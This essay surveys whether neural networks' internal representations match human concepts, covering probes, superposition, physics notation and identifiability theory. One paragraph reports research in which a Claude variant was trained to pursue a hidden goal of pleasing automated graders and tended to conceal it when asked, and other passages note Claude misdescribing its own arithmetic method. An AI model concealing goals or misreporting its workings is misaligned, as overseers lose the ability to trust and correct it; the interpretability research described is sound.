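# Should We Expect the Internal Representations of Neural Networks to Be Human-Interpretable?

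## What is an internal representation, and what would make it interpretable?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it as well as its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the function's overall shape and a training procedure, which then adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good. Nobody chooses what any of the numbers come to represent. Researchers can read every number to full precision and still not know how the network does its task, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

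Researchers disagree about whether we should expect a neural network's internal representations to match concepts people have words for. A physicist describes a thrown ball using speed, mass and energy. A network trained to predict where the ball lands might compute with the same quantities, with unusual mixtures of them, or with something no physicist has thought of.

The basic vocabulary is small. A network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list that a layer produces for one input is an activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. In a simple network a neuron's value is

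max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are values from the layer before, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced how such sums produce a car detector in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One neuron has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part. To see why that works, suppose that the window and wheel detectors each give 1 when their part is present, that both weights are 1 and that b is −1.5. Windows alone give 0, wheels alone give 0, and the two together give 0.5. The neuron is now a crude car detector, and three numbers explain why. A set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, like this one, is a circuit.

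In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program without its source code. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its memory. To understand the instructions, an engineer must first find out how the memory divides into variables and what each variable holds.

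### Features, bases and superposition

A feature, the counterpart of a variable, is a unit of content that a network is thought to represent, such as "wheel" or "curve". Researchers often identify a feature with a direction, which is a fixed mixture of neurons (for example, 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another). They measure how strongly the feature is present by how far the activation extends in that direction.

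A basis is a set of axes for reading an activation, and the individual neurons form one of many possible bases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that neurons deserve special attention when an operation such as max(0, ·) acts on each one separately, because this gives the neuron axes a meaning that other axes lack. No operation singles out the neurons in the residual stream of a transformer (the running total to which each layer of a modern language model adds its output), so a feature may lie in any direction.

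Even where neurons are special, many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property the three share.

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds fairly purely to cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly respond to dogs. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so features that seldom occur together can share neurons with little interference. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez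 and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

The usual tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect the items one by one as candidate features. The method assumes that features are linear and that few are active at once. Researchers dispute whether the items are the original network's own parts.

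### Three tests for a representation

Machine learning researchers may call any activation a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, because they want representations to explain why a system succeeds or fails. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) took three conditions for representation that many of them accept and turned each into an experiment on a network.

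**Information.** The activations must carry information about the property in question, for example whether a word is a noun. The instrument here is the probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity off a network's activations. If H(Z) is one's uncertainty about the property Z beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once one has seen the activation h, the information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

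A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than H(Z | h). If that error is small, h must therefore contain the information about Z.

**Use.** The network must use that information to do its task. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In Harding's version, the experimenter removes the information about one property, leaves everything else unchanged and checks whether performance gets worse. Leaving everything else unchanged is hard because one activation carries information about many properties at once. An experimenter who means to erase whether a noun is singular or plural may also damage the information about the sentence's grammar, and that damage will make the output worse whether or not the network uses the noun's number.

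**Misrepresentation.** The activations must be able to represent the property incorrectly. Harding imagines a language model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activation towards "noun" should make the model accept the sentence.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what looks like a real case of misrepresentation. In Claude, the company's model, a circuit that is on by default makes it reply that it has too little information to answer, and a feature for known entities switches that circuit off. The feature sometimes activates for a familiar name even when the model has no other information about the person, and Claude then gives an invented answer. When the researchers activated the feature by hand for "Michael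 Batkin", an unknown name, Claude consistently answered that he plays chess.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the last test, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that Harding ties every verdict to one particular task, which makes the account less general. The second objection seems fair, but an example in Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), *Use and usability*, counts against the first. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the visual scene reaches left for an object on the right, yet the visual system carries exactly as much information as before, so statistics alone cannot identify the mistake. Statistics also cannot settle what a state is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with edges in the image, the boundaries of objects and bits of texture.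 *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the idea of misrepresentation to a network that almost implements a circuit for judging whether two things are the same. Where the match breaks down, it is natural to describe the network as misrepresenting two different inputs as the same, which helps to explain its wrong output.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

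A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information it reads. Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrate this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a grid, which it did without error. Such a network divides the image into patches and keeps a separate activation for each patch, plus one summary activation from which it computes the answer. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the total count from these activations. They also swapped activations between runs on different images, an intervention called activation patching.

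In the last layers, a probe could read the count from a single object's patch with over 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping that patch's activation didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, yet swapping their activations could change the answer. When the experimenters copied one square's activation from a run on a two-object image into a run on an image of that square alone, the answer went from one to two. A probe could also read the count from the summary activation by the middle layers, but swapping that activation affected the answer only in the last ones. Huang and Chang suggest that by the end the patches hold a count that no later step uses, though they call this account preliminary.

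Their middle-layer result also limits what an intervention can prove. Transplanting one patch from a three-object image into a run on a one-object image raised the answer to two but never to three, so the patch contributed something other than an accurate total.

A probe can also mislead by detecting something other than the property it is meant to find. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) considers a probe for grammatical category. Because particular words tend to belong to particular categories, the probe may succeed by identifying the word, even if the network has no separate record of categories. A probe's accuracy also doesn't reliably show how much the information matters to the network's performance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which Elazar and colleagues deleted the information that probes had found and measured how much performance on the task fell.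 The drop did not necessarily correspond to the probe's accuracy.

### Content, encoding and method

A representation has a content, which is what it is about, and an encoding, which is how that content is laid out. For example, 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, and the choice between the two scales is a convention that no fact about heat settles. Suppose one network represents a room's temperature as a neuron with the value 20, and another represents it as a neuron with the value 68. The content is the same, but the encoding differs. Since F = 1.8C + 32, a probe that can multiply and add will read degrees Celsius equally well from either network. Training the probe includes finding the right multiplier and constant, so its success is no evidence that a network "uses Celsius".

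Other encodings differ by more than a multiplier and a constant. A network could store the temperature as separate digits, or in a row of neurons that each respond to a narrow band of temperatures. These differences affect what later layers can easily do. Baker and colleagues give the example of the eye, whose output contains the information needed to identify an object, but no simple linear readout can extract that information until the brain re-encodes it.

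A network's method is distinct from its encoding. To predict whether a puddle will freeze, a network can compare the temperature with a threshold, and this method is the same whether the threshold is encoded as 0 in Celsius or 32 in Fahrenheit. A network that instead compares the day with memorised cases uses a different method, even if every case is in Celsius.

The three are also separate in real networks. Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one path approximates the sum while another determines its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. The content is ordinary arithmetic, but the method is not the one schools teach.

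Discussions of interpretability often blur these distinctions, partly because "feature" is used in two senses. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that Olah and colleagues use it both for something inside the network and for something in the picture, such as a cat's whiskers. Philosophers call the internal state the vehicle and the thing it is about the content. The neuroscientist David Marr also distinguished three levels of analysis, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as the goal of a computation, the algorithm together with its representations, and the physical machinery. These do not quite match the threefold division, because the middle level combines encoding and method, and a network can be ordinary in one but peculiar in the other.

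### Three senses of "interpretable"

The word "interpretable" covers at least three situations, and much of the disagreement over whether networks are interpretable comes from sliding between them.

An internal representation may be familiar, meaning that it matches a concept people already use. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are an example. Olah and colleagues understood them well enough to set new weights by hand and get detectors that behaved much like the originals.

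It may instead be translatable, meaning that nobody had a term for it beforehand but someone can supply one with effort. For example, the same network contains neurons that respond when one side of their field of view is full of fine detail and the other side is smooth. The researchers had not expected these neurons and were confused at first, but the explanation turned out to be short. A sharp object in front of a blurred background produces this contrast, so the neurons help to find the edges of objects.

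Finally, the concept may be alien, meaning that it matters to the computation but no human could come to understand it. Nobody can therefore give a clear example of such a concept, and the field's definitions can hide the possibility that one exists. Barez and colleagues allow that a concept may lack any natural human description, but they define a feature as a representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. Olah had already found such definitions unsatisfactory because they exclude any feature that people do not understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true, which is a good reason to hope for it but hardly evidence for it.

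When we ask whether to expect familiar, translatable or alien representations, we should ask separately about content, encoding and method. For example, a network that predicts the paths of balls might represent speed, which is familiar content, but encode it in its own unit, which takes a little translation. It might then reach its predictions by steps unlike those in any textbook. Physics is a good test case because physicists largely agree on which quantities matter and know which of their choices, such as units or the sign of a charge, are conventions.

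Whether internal representations are interpretable matters to anyone who wants to check what a model is computing. Asking the model is unreliable. When Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. Barez and colleagues stress that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Looking inside the model can reveal things that questioning does not. Researchers at Anthropic trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, satisfying the biases of the automated graders used in training. The variant tended not to reveal the goal when asked directly, but features for it showed up in the activations.

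That search succeeded because the researchers could recognise what they found. If the same content had been encoded in a way their tools did not cover, they might have wrongly concluded that it was absent. A better decoder would fix that problem, but it would not help if the content were a concept that no person could grasp.

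## What does notation do for a human reasoner, and does a network have the same needs?

Physicists invent notation to help people think, which is one reason to expect a network to represent things differently. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) describes Einstein's summation convention, Dirac's bra-ket notation and Feynman diagrams as tools that assist human cognition. He concludes that we shouldn't expect a machine's "internal notation" to resemble ours.

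A notation is a system of written signs with rules for manipulating them, so strictly speaking a network has encodings and no notation. Whether Schwartz's conclusion follows depends on what notations do for people. They save memory, make symmetries visible, let people calculate by rule and help them communicate. Only some of these benefits would help a network.

### Saving memory

Suppose a physicist multiplies a list of three numbers, x, by a 3 × 3 table, A, to get a new list, y. The first entry is y₁ = A₁₁x₁ + A₁₂x₂ + A₁₃x₃, and two more lines like it follow. Einstein's summation convention replaces all three with

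yᵢ = Aᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the repeated j means "add up over every value of j". The formula stays the same length however long the lists are. GPT-2, an early language model, has 768 numbers in its residual stream for each word or word fragment, and for lists of that size the same short line stands for 768 equations with 768 products each. Dirac (1939), in *A new notation for quantum mechanics*, gave the summation convention as an example of what good notation does. It makes the important combinations of quantities easy to write and the unimportant ones difficult or impossible.

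Short formulas matter because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, calculated how much searching is needed to solve a puzzle in which two weights hang from ropes and three pulleys, and the solver has to find the ratio of the weights. They compared a list of sentences with a diagram containing the same information, and applied the same rules of physics to both. Solving the puzzle from the sentences took 138 checks of list items. In the last of the seven steps, for example, the solver needs the tensions in two ropes, one worked out five steps earlier, and must go through the whole list to make sure that no third rope supports the weight. The diagram shows everything attached to the weight in one place, so the solver does almost no searching. The figure of 138 depends on the simple search procedure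 that Larkin and Simon assumed, but everyone they had watched try the puzzle used pencil and paper.

Numerals also let people do part of a calculation on paper instead of in their heads. Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, divide a multiplication such as 40 × 300 into five steps: find the powers of ten (1 and 2), add them (3), find the digits (4 and 3), multiply them (12) and attach the power (12,000). In Arabic numerals a digit's position shows its power of ten, so Zhang and Norman count three of the five steps as taking place on paper. Greek numerals use one letter for 3 and an unrelated letter for 300, so people must do all five steps in their heads. A larger base makes numerals shorter, but people must memorise larger addition and multiplication tables.

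### Making symmetries visible

A symmetry is a change that leaves something the same. For example, swapping the two numbers in a multiplication doesn't change the product. Iverson, who designed the programming language APL, points out in *Notation as a Tool of Thought* (1979) that a reader can see this kind of symmetry in a table of results, because the half above the diagonal mirrors the half below. He also shows how a good layout can suggest a formula. We can add the numbers from 1 to 5 by writing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 underneath. Each of the five columns adds up to 6, so the two rows total 30 and one row totals 15. The same layout gives N(N + 1)/2 for the sum of the numbers from 1 to N.

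Particle physics has a more dramatic case. When theorists use Feynman diagrams to calculate how five gluons (the particles that carry the strong nuclear force) scatter off one another, they get hundreds of lines of algebra. In 1986 Parke and Taylor found that the answer is a single fraction. Physicists write it in spinor-helicity notation, which describes each particle by a pair of complex numbers and uses ⟨ij⟩ for a particular combination of the pairs for particles i and j. Apart from constant factors, the answer for one arrangement of the gluons' spins is

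⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨45⟩⟨51⟩).

The denominator goes round the five particles in a circle, so it stays the same if we relabel 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and so on. This symmetry would be very hard to notice in a formula hundreds of lines long. But the notation doesn't produce the short form by itself. Cheung, Dersy and Schwartz explain in *Learning the Simplicity of Scattering Amplitudes* that the brackets obey identities that allow countless ways of writing the same quantity, most of them long.

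Dirac's notation separates the state of a physical system from the way someone chooses to describe it. The "ket" |Ψ⟩ stands for the state of, say, an electron. Combining it with the "bra" ⟨x| gives a number, ⟨x|Ψ⟩, which determines how likely the electron is to be found at position x. Similarly, ⟨p|Ψ⟩ determines how likely it is to have momentum p. The older notation, Ψ(x), builds position into the description. With bras and kets, a reader can see that position and momentum are two bases for describing the same state, much as the neurons are one basis for describing an activation.

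### Calculating by rule

In 1884 and 1885 Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English physicist, rewrote James Clerk Maxwell's twenty equations of electricity and magnetism as four. The historian Bruce Hunt describes how he did it in Physics Today (2012). Maxwell had written most of his equations in separate x, y and z coordinates and had based them on two "potentials", which textbooks now call A and φ. Heaviside wanted equations for the electric field E and the magnetic field H themselves. He started from Maxwell's relation

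E = −∂A/∂t − ∇φ,

where ∂/∂t means the rate of change over time and ∇φ, the gradient, is the slope of φ in space. He then took the curl of both sides, written ∇×, which measures how much a field circulates around a point. The curl of a gradient is always zero, so φ drops out. Swapping the order of the space and time derivatives leaves the curl of A, which equals μH, where μ is a property of the material. The result is

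∇ × E = −μ ∂H/∂t.

A student can follow this without picturing a field, because every step applies a rule to the symbols. In coordinates, the last line alone becomes three equations, the first of which is ∂E_z/∂y − ∂E_y/∂z = −μ ∂H_x/∂t.

Vector notation accounts for only part of the reduction from twenty equations to Heaviside's four. His four become eight when written in coordinates, so the rest of the reduction came from eliminating quantities, including the potentials, which changed what the equations described.

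### Communicating

Two electrons can interact by exchanging any number of "virtual" photons. As Kaiser explains in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, physicists had to add up the contributions from every possibility. They could stop after the first few because the electron's charge is small, and each extra photon brings in a factor of about 1/137. In the late 1940s Richard Feynman introduced small line drawings, each standing for a term in the sum, to simplify these calculations.

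The drawings soon became a common language. Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) traces how young theorists learned to frame their research in terms of the drawings, adapted them and reinterpreted them. A notation helps people communicate only if others learn it. Heaviside published his new equations in a trade journal, the *Electrician*, where most readers probably skipped the unfamiliar symbols. A new editor later cancelled his articles, saying he had asked around and found nobody who read them.

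### One number in two encodings

Any way of writing something down makes some facts easy to find and others hard. Marr (1982) defined a representation as a formal system for making certain kinds of information explicit, and noted that other information then fades into the background. Decimal numerals make it obvious that 1,000 is a power of ten but not that 1,024 is a power of two. In binary, 1,024 is 10000000000 and 1,000 is 1111101000, so the power of two is easy to see and the power of ten is not.

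Larkin and Simon call two representations informationally equivalent if people can reconstruct each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to work out from one is quick and easy to work out from the other. Representations can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent, as two encodings of 375 illustrate. We can write the number as its digits, (3, 7, 5), or as its remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13, which are (4, 1, 11). Since 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 and the three divisors have no common factors, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 has its own set of remainders, so the two encodings contain the same information for those numbers.

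Now suppose we add 248. With digits, 5 + 8 is 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 7 + 4 + 1 is 12, so we write 2 and carry 1, and 3 + 2 + 1 is 6. The answer is 623, and we couldn't finish each column until we knew the carry from the one to its right. The remainders of 248 are (3, 6, 1). Adding them to (4, 1, 11) position by position gives (7, 7, 12). The first 7 becomes 0, because 7 divided by 7 leaves no remainder, and this gives (0, 7, 12), the remainders of 623. Nothing was carried from one position to another, so three people could have done the three sums at the same time without talking.

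Comparing sizes is much easier with digits. To see that 385 is larger than 375, we read from the left until two digits differ. The remainders of 385 are (0, 0, 8), and each is smaller than its counterpart in (4, 1, 11), even though the number is larger. To compare the two, we more or less have to rebuild them. One recipe for a number with remainders (a, b, c) is to calculate

715a + 364b + 924c

and take the remainder on division by 1,001. For (4, 1, 11) the sum is 13,388, and taking away 13 × 1,001 leaves 375.

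How easy an encoding is to use also depends on the user. Larkin and Simon observe that Serbian and Croatian are nearly the same language when spoken, but that readers used to one alphabet struggle with newspapers in the other. They also suggest that physics students will find diagrams largely useless if they haven't learned rules for drawing conclusions from them. The poor reputation of Roman numerals may come partly from the methods people imagine using with them. Marr thought they made multiplication so hard that they held back Roman mathematics, but *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* disputes this, with simulations suggesting that Roman numerals are computationally similar to Arabic ones and demand less of a person's internal resources.

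### What carries over to a network

A person has a small working memory but can take as many steps as time allows, with help from paper and colleagues. A network has almost the opposite constraints. GPT-2's residual stream holds 768 numbers for each of up to 1,024 word fragments, or up to 786,432 numbers in total, and each layer processes them in parallel. But each pass runs through a fixed series of layers, with no external storage for intermediate results.

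The philosopher A. N. Whitehead, whom Iverson quotes, said that good notation relieves the brain of unnecessary work. Most of that relief wouldn't help a network. Writing E instead of three components gives a physicist less to keep track of, but a network that represents the field at a point must still store three numbers. A network's memory is limited, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, features have to share the available neurons. Shorter symbols wouldn't ease that shortage, but eliminating redundant quantities, as Heaviside did with the potentials, might.

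Schwartz suspects that machines won't value symmetries as much as we do. Symmetries matter to us, he argues, because they make physics simpler to understand, while electromagnetic fields behave the same way whether or not anyone knows about relativity. This conclusion seems hasty. Writing a symmetry down helps only those who can read it, but the symmetry itself also reduces how much there is to learn. A multiplication table for the ten digits has 100 entries, and anyone who knows that the order doesn't matter needs only 55 of them. A network with a limited number of weights and training examples could benefit in the same way.

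Like a person calculating by rule, a network needs an encoding that suits the operations it can perform. Its basic operations are weighted sums and simple functions such as max(0, ·), so an encoding is convenient if those operations can carry out the calculation. Digits are therefore good for comparing sizes. The weighted sum 100a + 10b + c turns three digits into a magnitude, and subtracting one magnitude from another shows which number is larger. The recipe for recovering a number from its remainders also starts with a weighted sum, but it then requires the remainder on division by 1,001, which no weighted sum can provide. For addition, remainders suit parallel hardware because no position depends on a carry from another. But carrying is less of an obstacle for a network than for a child, because a neuron can find out whether 375 + 248 carries into the hundreds by testing directly whether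 75 + 48 reaches 100.

Marr described a similar choice in computer engineering. Electronic circuits work best in binary, but people enter decimal numbers and want decimal answers. General-purpose computers convert the numbers to binary and back, while most pocket calculators of the time worked directly in decimal, which made their circuits less efficient. No engineer makes this choice for a neural network, and training may not settle it.

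Communication inside a network doesn't require a public notation either. *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability*, which uses diagrams from physics to help people follow the operations in a transformer, describes the residual stream as the network's main communication channel. Later layers must be able to use what earlier layers have added to it, but because all the layers are trained together, their code doesn't need to be understood outside the network. Suppose a network stores a quantity along one direction in the residual stream. Reversing the quantity's sign both wherever a layer writes it and wherever a layer reads it would leave the output unchanged. Physicists could likewise agree to call electrons positive and protons negative without changing any prediction. They keep the existing convention because their textbooks and colleagues use it, a reason that doesn't apply to a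 network.

### When a language model writes out its reasoning

One reply is that language models do use human notation, since they write out equations and long chains of reasoning before they answer. Schwartz himself mentions Minerva, a Google model that learned from scientific web pages and explains its answers in text and equations. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers. The text can therefore store intermediate results and allow more steps than a single pass. Notation in that text can save memory and support calculation by rule, as it does for people working on paper.

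But it shows little about the activations, because a model that learns to predict what people write will produce decimal numerals and algebra whatever encoding it uses in between. The distinction between external and internal representations of numbers matters even in people, as De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm stress. Someone who writes "375" need not have three digits in their head. We also can't reliably infer the method from the text. For example, Claude mistakenly said that it had carried the one when it added 36 and 59.

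Cheung and colleagues built a system that shortens long expressions in spinor-helicity notation, which physicists write with brackets. One network, a transformer, reads an expression in this notation and writes a shorter one. This works for about a dozen terms, but real calculations can have hundreds. A second network therefore assigns each term a vector, so that terms likely to cancel or combine lie close together. The system groups neighbouring terms, gives each group to the transformer and repeats the process. It recovered the Parke–Taylor fraction for five gluons this way. The vectors encode a relation between terms that the brackets leave implicit. The researchers trained the second network specifically to do this, so the example isn't evidence of what a network would develop without such guidance. But it does show that a system can read and write a notation well while using a very different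 encoding for part of the task.

A model still has to distinguish the signs in its input and choose among them for its output, so the activations near both ends of the network must carry information about those signs. Experiments are needed to find out how far a convention such as base 10 extends into the layers between.

Schwartz's conclusion is therefore convincing for signs and conventions, but less so for the structure that notation helps people to see. A network trained on measurements of electric and magnetic fields does not need a counterpart of the symbol ∇× or our choice of which charge to call positive. But it might well represent the relation in Heaviside's equation, that a changing magnetic field goes with a circulating electric one, because this relation helps to predict the measurements. We should expect networks to represent human conventions mainly where the data contain them,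 for example if every measurement is in volts per metre or every number is in decimal digits.

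## Does training favour one encoding over another?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The activations affect the loss only through the outputs, so two encodings that lead to the same outputs have the same loss. Many changes of encoding can leave the outputs the same, and the simplest is reversing the sign of a stored quantity.

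### The change-of-variables argument

Suppose a layer receives the position and velocity of a ball on a spring and passes them on. The next layer computes the force on the ball, which is minus twice the position. In the obvious arrangement, one neuron holds the position and another holds the velocity. For position 3 and velocity 1, the activation is (3, 1), and the next layer applies weights (−2, 0) to get a force of −6.

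A second network multiplies the state by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). It therefore stores

(2 × 3 + 1 × 1, 1 × 3 + 1 × 1) = (7, 4).

The inverse matrix, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), recovers the original numbers: 7 − 4 = 3 and −7 + 2 × 4 = 1. The next layer's weights can include this inverse, so it doesn't need a separate step. If the stored numbers are a and b, the position is a − b and the force is −2a + 2b. With weights (−2, 2), the next layer computes the force from (7, 4) as −14 + 8 = −6.

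The two networks agree for every position and velocity, so their losses are identical and more data would never separate them. Yet neither 7 nor 4 is a position or a velocity. Any other matrix with an inverse would have worked too. *RSQ* (2025), a method for compressing language models, relies on the same cancellation, which it writes as

W₂W₁X = (W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁)X,

where X is the input, the W's are the weights of two layers, Q is a rotation and Qᵀ undoes it.

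*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) rotated the residual stream of a trained language model with 200 million weights by multiplying a random rotation, or its inverse, into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The loss, about 3.02 beforehand, rose by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. Engineers now use this method routinely. For example, *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated the residual stream of Meta's Llama-2 models to make them easier to compress.

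A transformer's activations can be re-encoded by a rotation but not by every invertible matrix, because the transformer repeatedly divides activations by their length. A rotation preserves length, whereas the matrix in the example stretches (3, 1), of length 3.2, into (7, 4), of length 8.1. *ConQuR* (2026) explains that the layers must also share one rotation, because they all add to the same running total. Many rotations are still possible, since the residual stream in Elhage and colleagues' model has 1,280 dimensions and a rotation of it has 818,560 independent angles.

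The two networks differ only in their encoding, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and a linear probe would find position and velocity in either one. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that we'll find a "position neuron", but not to doubt that the network represents position.

### Can the data identify the true variables?

A network could also mix the variables in a way that no matrix can undo, which would be more worrying. Statisticians study the problem of recovering mixed variables under the name independent component analysis. In the standard example, two people talk in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone.

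Voices can be recovered from weighted sums if they are independent and their values don't follow a bell curve. Two independent bell curves of equal width form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. Even when both conditions hold, according to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the data don't determine the sources' zero point, scale (and so their unit) or order, and some bell-curve noise remains ambiguous. A convention can settle all of these except the noise.

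If the mixing can be any smooth, reversible function, the guarantee disappears. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are then infinitely many solutions. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes a 1952 construction by Georges Darmois that shows why. Suppose we have the heights and weights of many people, and we replace each person's weight by its percentile among people of the same height. Height and percentile are now independent, because knowing someone's height doesn't help us predict their percentile, and we can still recover their weight from the two together. But we could also have started with height plus weight, or some other mixture, and taken weight percentiles among people who share that value. Each choice gives a pair of independent variables, so we can't use independence alone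 to identify the true pair.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for networks that learn from unlabelled images. Disentanglement aims to give each factor behind the images, such as an object's size or colour, its own place in the representation. The theorem shows that any set of two or more independent factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the overall distribution stays the same. A generator that starts from the scrambled variables can produce the same images. A representation that separates one set of variables must therefore mix up the other, and nobody can tell from the images which set is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that infinite data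 would not help.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without knowing the true factors.

Extra assumptions can make it possible to recover the hidden variables. One is that the variables change over time and each is independent of the others' past, present and future values. A false solution must then satisfy many more conditions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) proposes another, that something observable changes how the hidden variables behave. In brain recordings, this could be which person the data come from. The variables must then be independent within each person's data, which also rules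 out false solutions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead restricts the mixing by assuming sparsity, which roughly means that each hidden variable affects only some of the measurements.

Even then, the results based on time do not determine the order of the variables, their signs, or whether an increasing function has been applied to each one. A network that stored the cube of a velocity would satisfy the theorem just as well as one that stored the velocity itself. Physical data also do not fit the assumptions neatly. Measurements of a moving ball form a time series, but the ball's next position depends on its current velocity, so position and velocity are not independent in the required sense.

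Wu (2026) proves in *Beyond ICA* that if a generator is built from linear pieces, as networks using max(0, ·) are, and its hidden variables fall into suitable clusters, then the data determine those variables up to multiplication by a matrix and the addition of a constant. This requires no labels or time series. The result is reassuring about content, since a linear probe could undo the remaining transformation. But it leaves the same freedom as in the spring example, so (7, 4) would still be an acceptable way to store (3, 1). The freedom shrinks to order, scale and zero point only if the variables are also independent within each cluster.

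These theorems all concern what the data can determine. Locatello and colleagues stress that a training method may still favour some solutions over others, and that it could happen to favour the true variables.

### Operations on single neurons

Many layers apply max(0, ·) to each neuron separately, so the encodings are no longer equivalent. For position −3 and velocity 1, the obvious encoding (−3, 1) becomes (0, 1), which loses the position. The mixed encoding (−5, −2) becomes (0, 0), which loses the velocity too, and later weights can't recover it. The only changes of encoding that later weights can always undo after max(0, ·) are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number.

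The activation function max(0, x) favours encodings in which it is useful to cut each neuron off at a threshold. This suits a wheel detector, because a wheel is either there or not, which is much the same reason people have a word for it. It suits velocity less well. The function's output is never negative, so a network may need one neuron for motion to the right and another for motion to the left, with a velocity of −4 stored as (0, 4). A physicist would use a single signed number, but could easily translate this pair. The function doesn't determine the unit of measurement, because multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and the next layer's weights can compensate.

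### The optimizer

The residual stream has no such operation to favour its axes. Yet Elhage and colleagues found that in a typical layer of their model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 positions sometimes took extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which reflects how prone a distribution is to extreme values and equals 3 for a bell curve. If features pointed in random directions, an activation's kurtosis should be about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations first.

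Elhage and colleagues ruled out the normalisation step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and tentatively attributed the effect to the optimiser, the rule that turns the network's errors into changes to its weights. They used Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight according to that weight's history, so its results depend on which axes the weights are written in. Plain gradient descent doesn't depend on the axes, so if we rotate a network, train it and rotate it back, we get the same network as if we had never rotated it.

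Caples and Neuhaus tested this suspicion in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same model of 12 million weights on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Both models reached the same loss, but gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps, which explains why nobody has repeated the comparison on a large model. The evidence that Adam causes a privileged basis is convincing for a model of this size.

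There is no reason for Adam's preferred axes to match human concepts. Adam favours them because the computer stores the weights along them, whatever the network is learning. The preference may also fade as engineers adopt other optimizers. Muon, a newer one, adjusts its steps along directions that it calculates from the whole table of weight changes, so it doesn't favour the storage axes. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that a version of Muon trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. However, engineers usually keep Adam for the table that turns words into activations. That table writes to the residual stream, so some preference for the stream's axes could survive.

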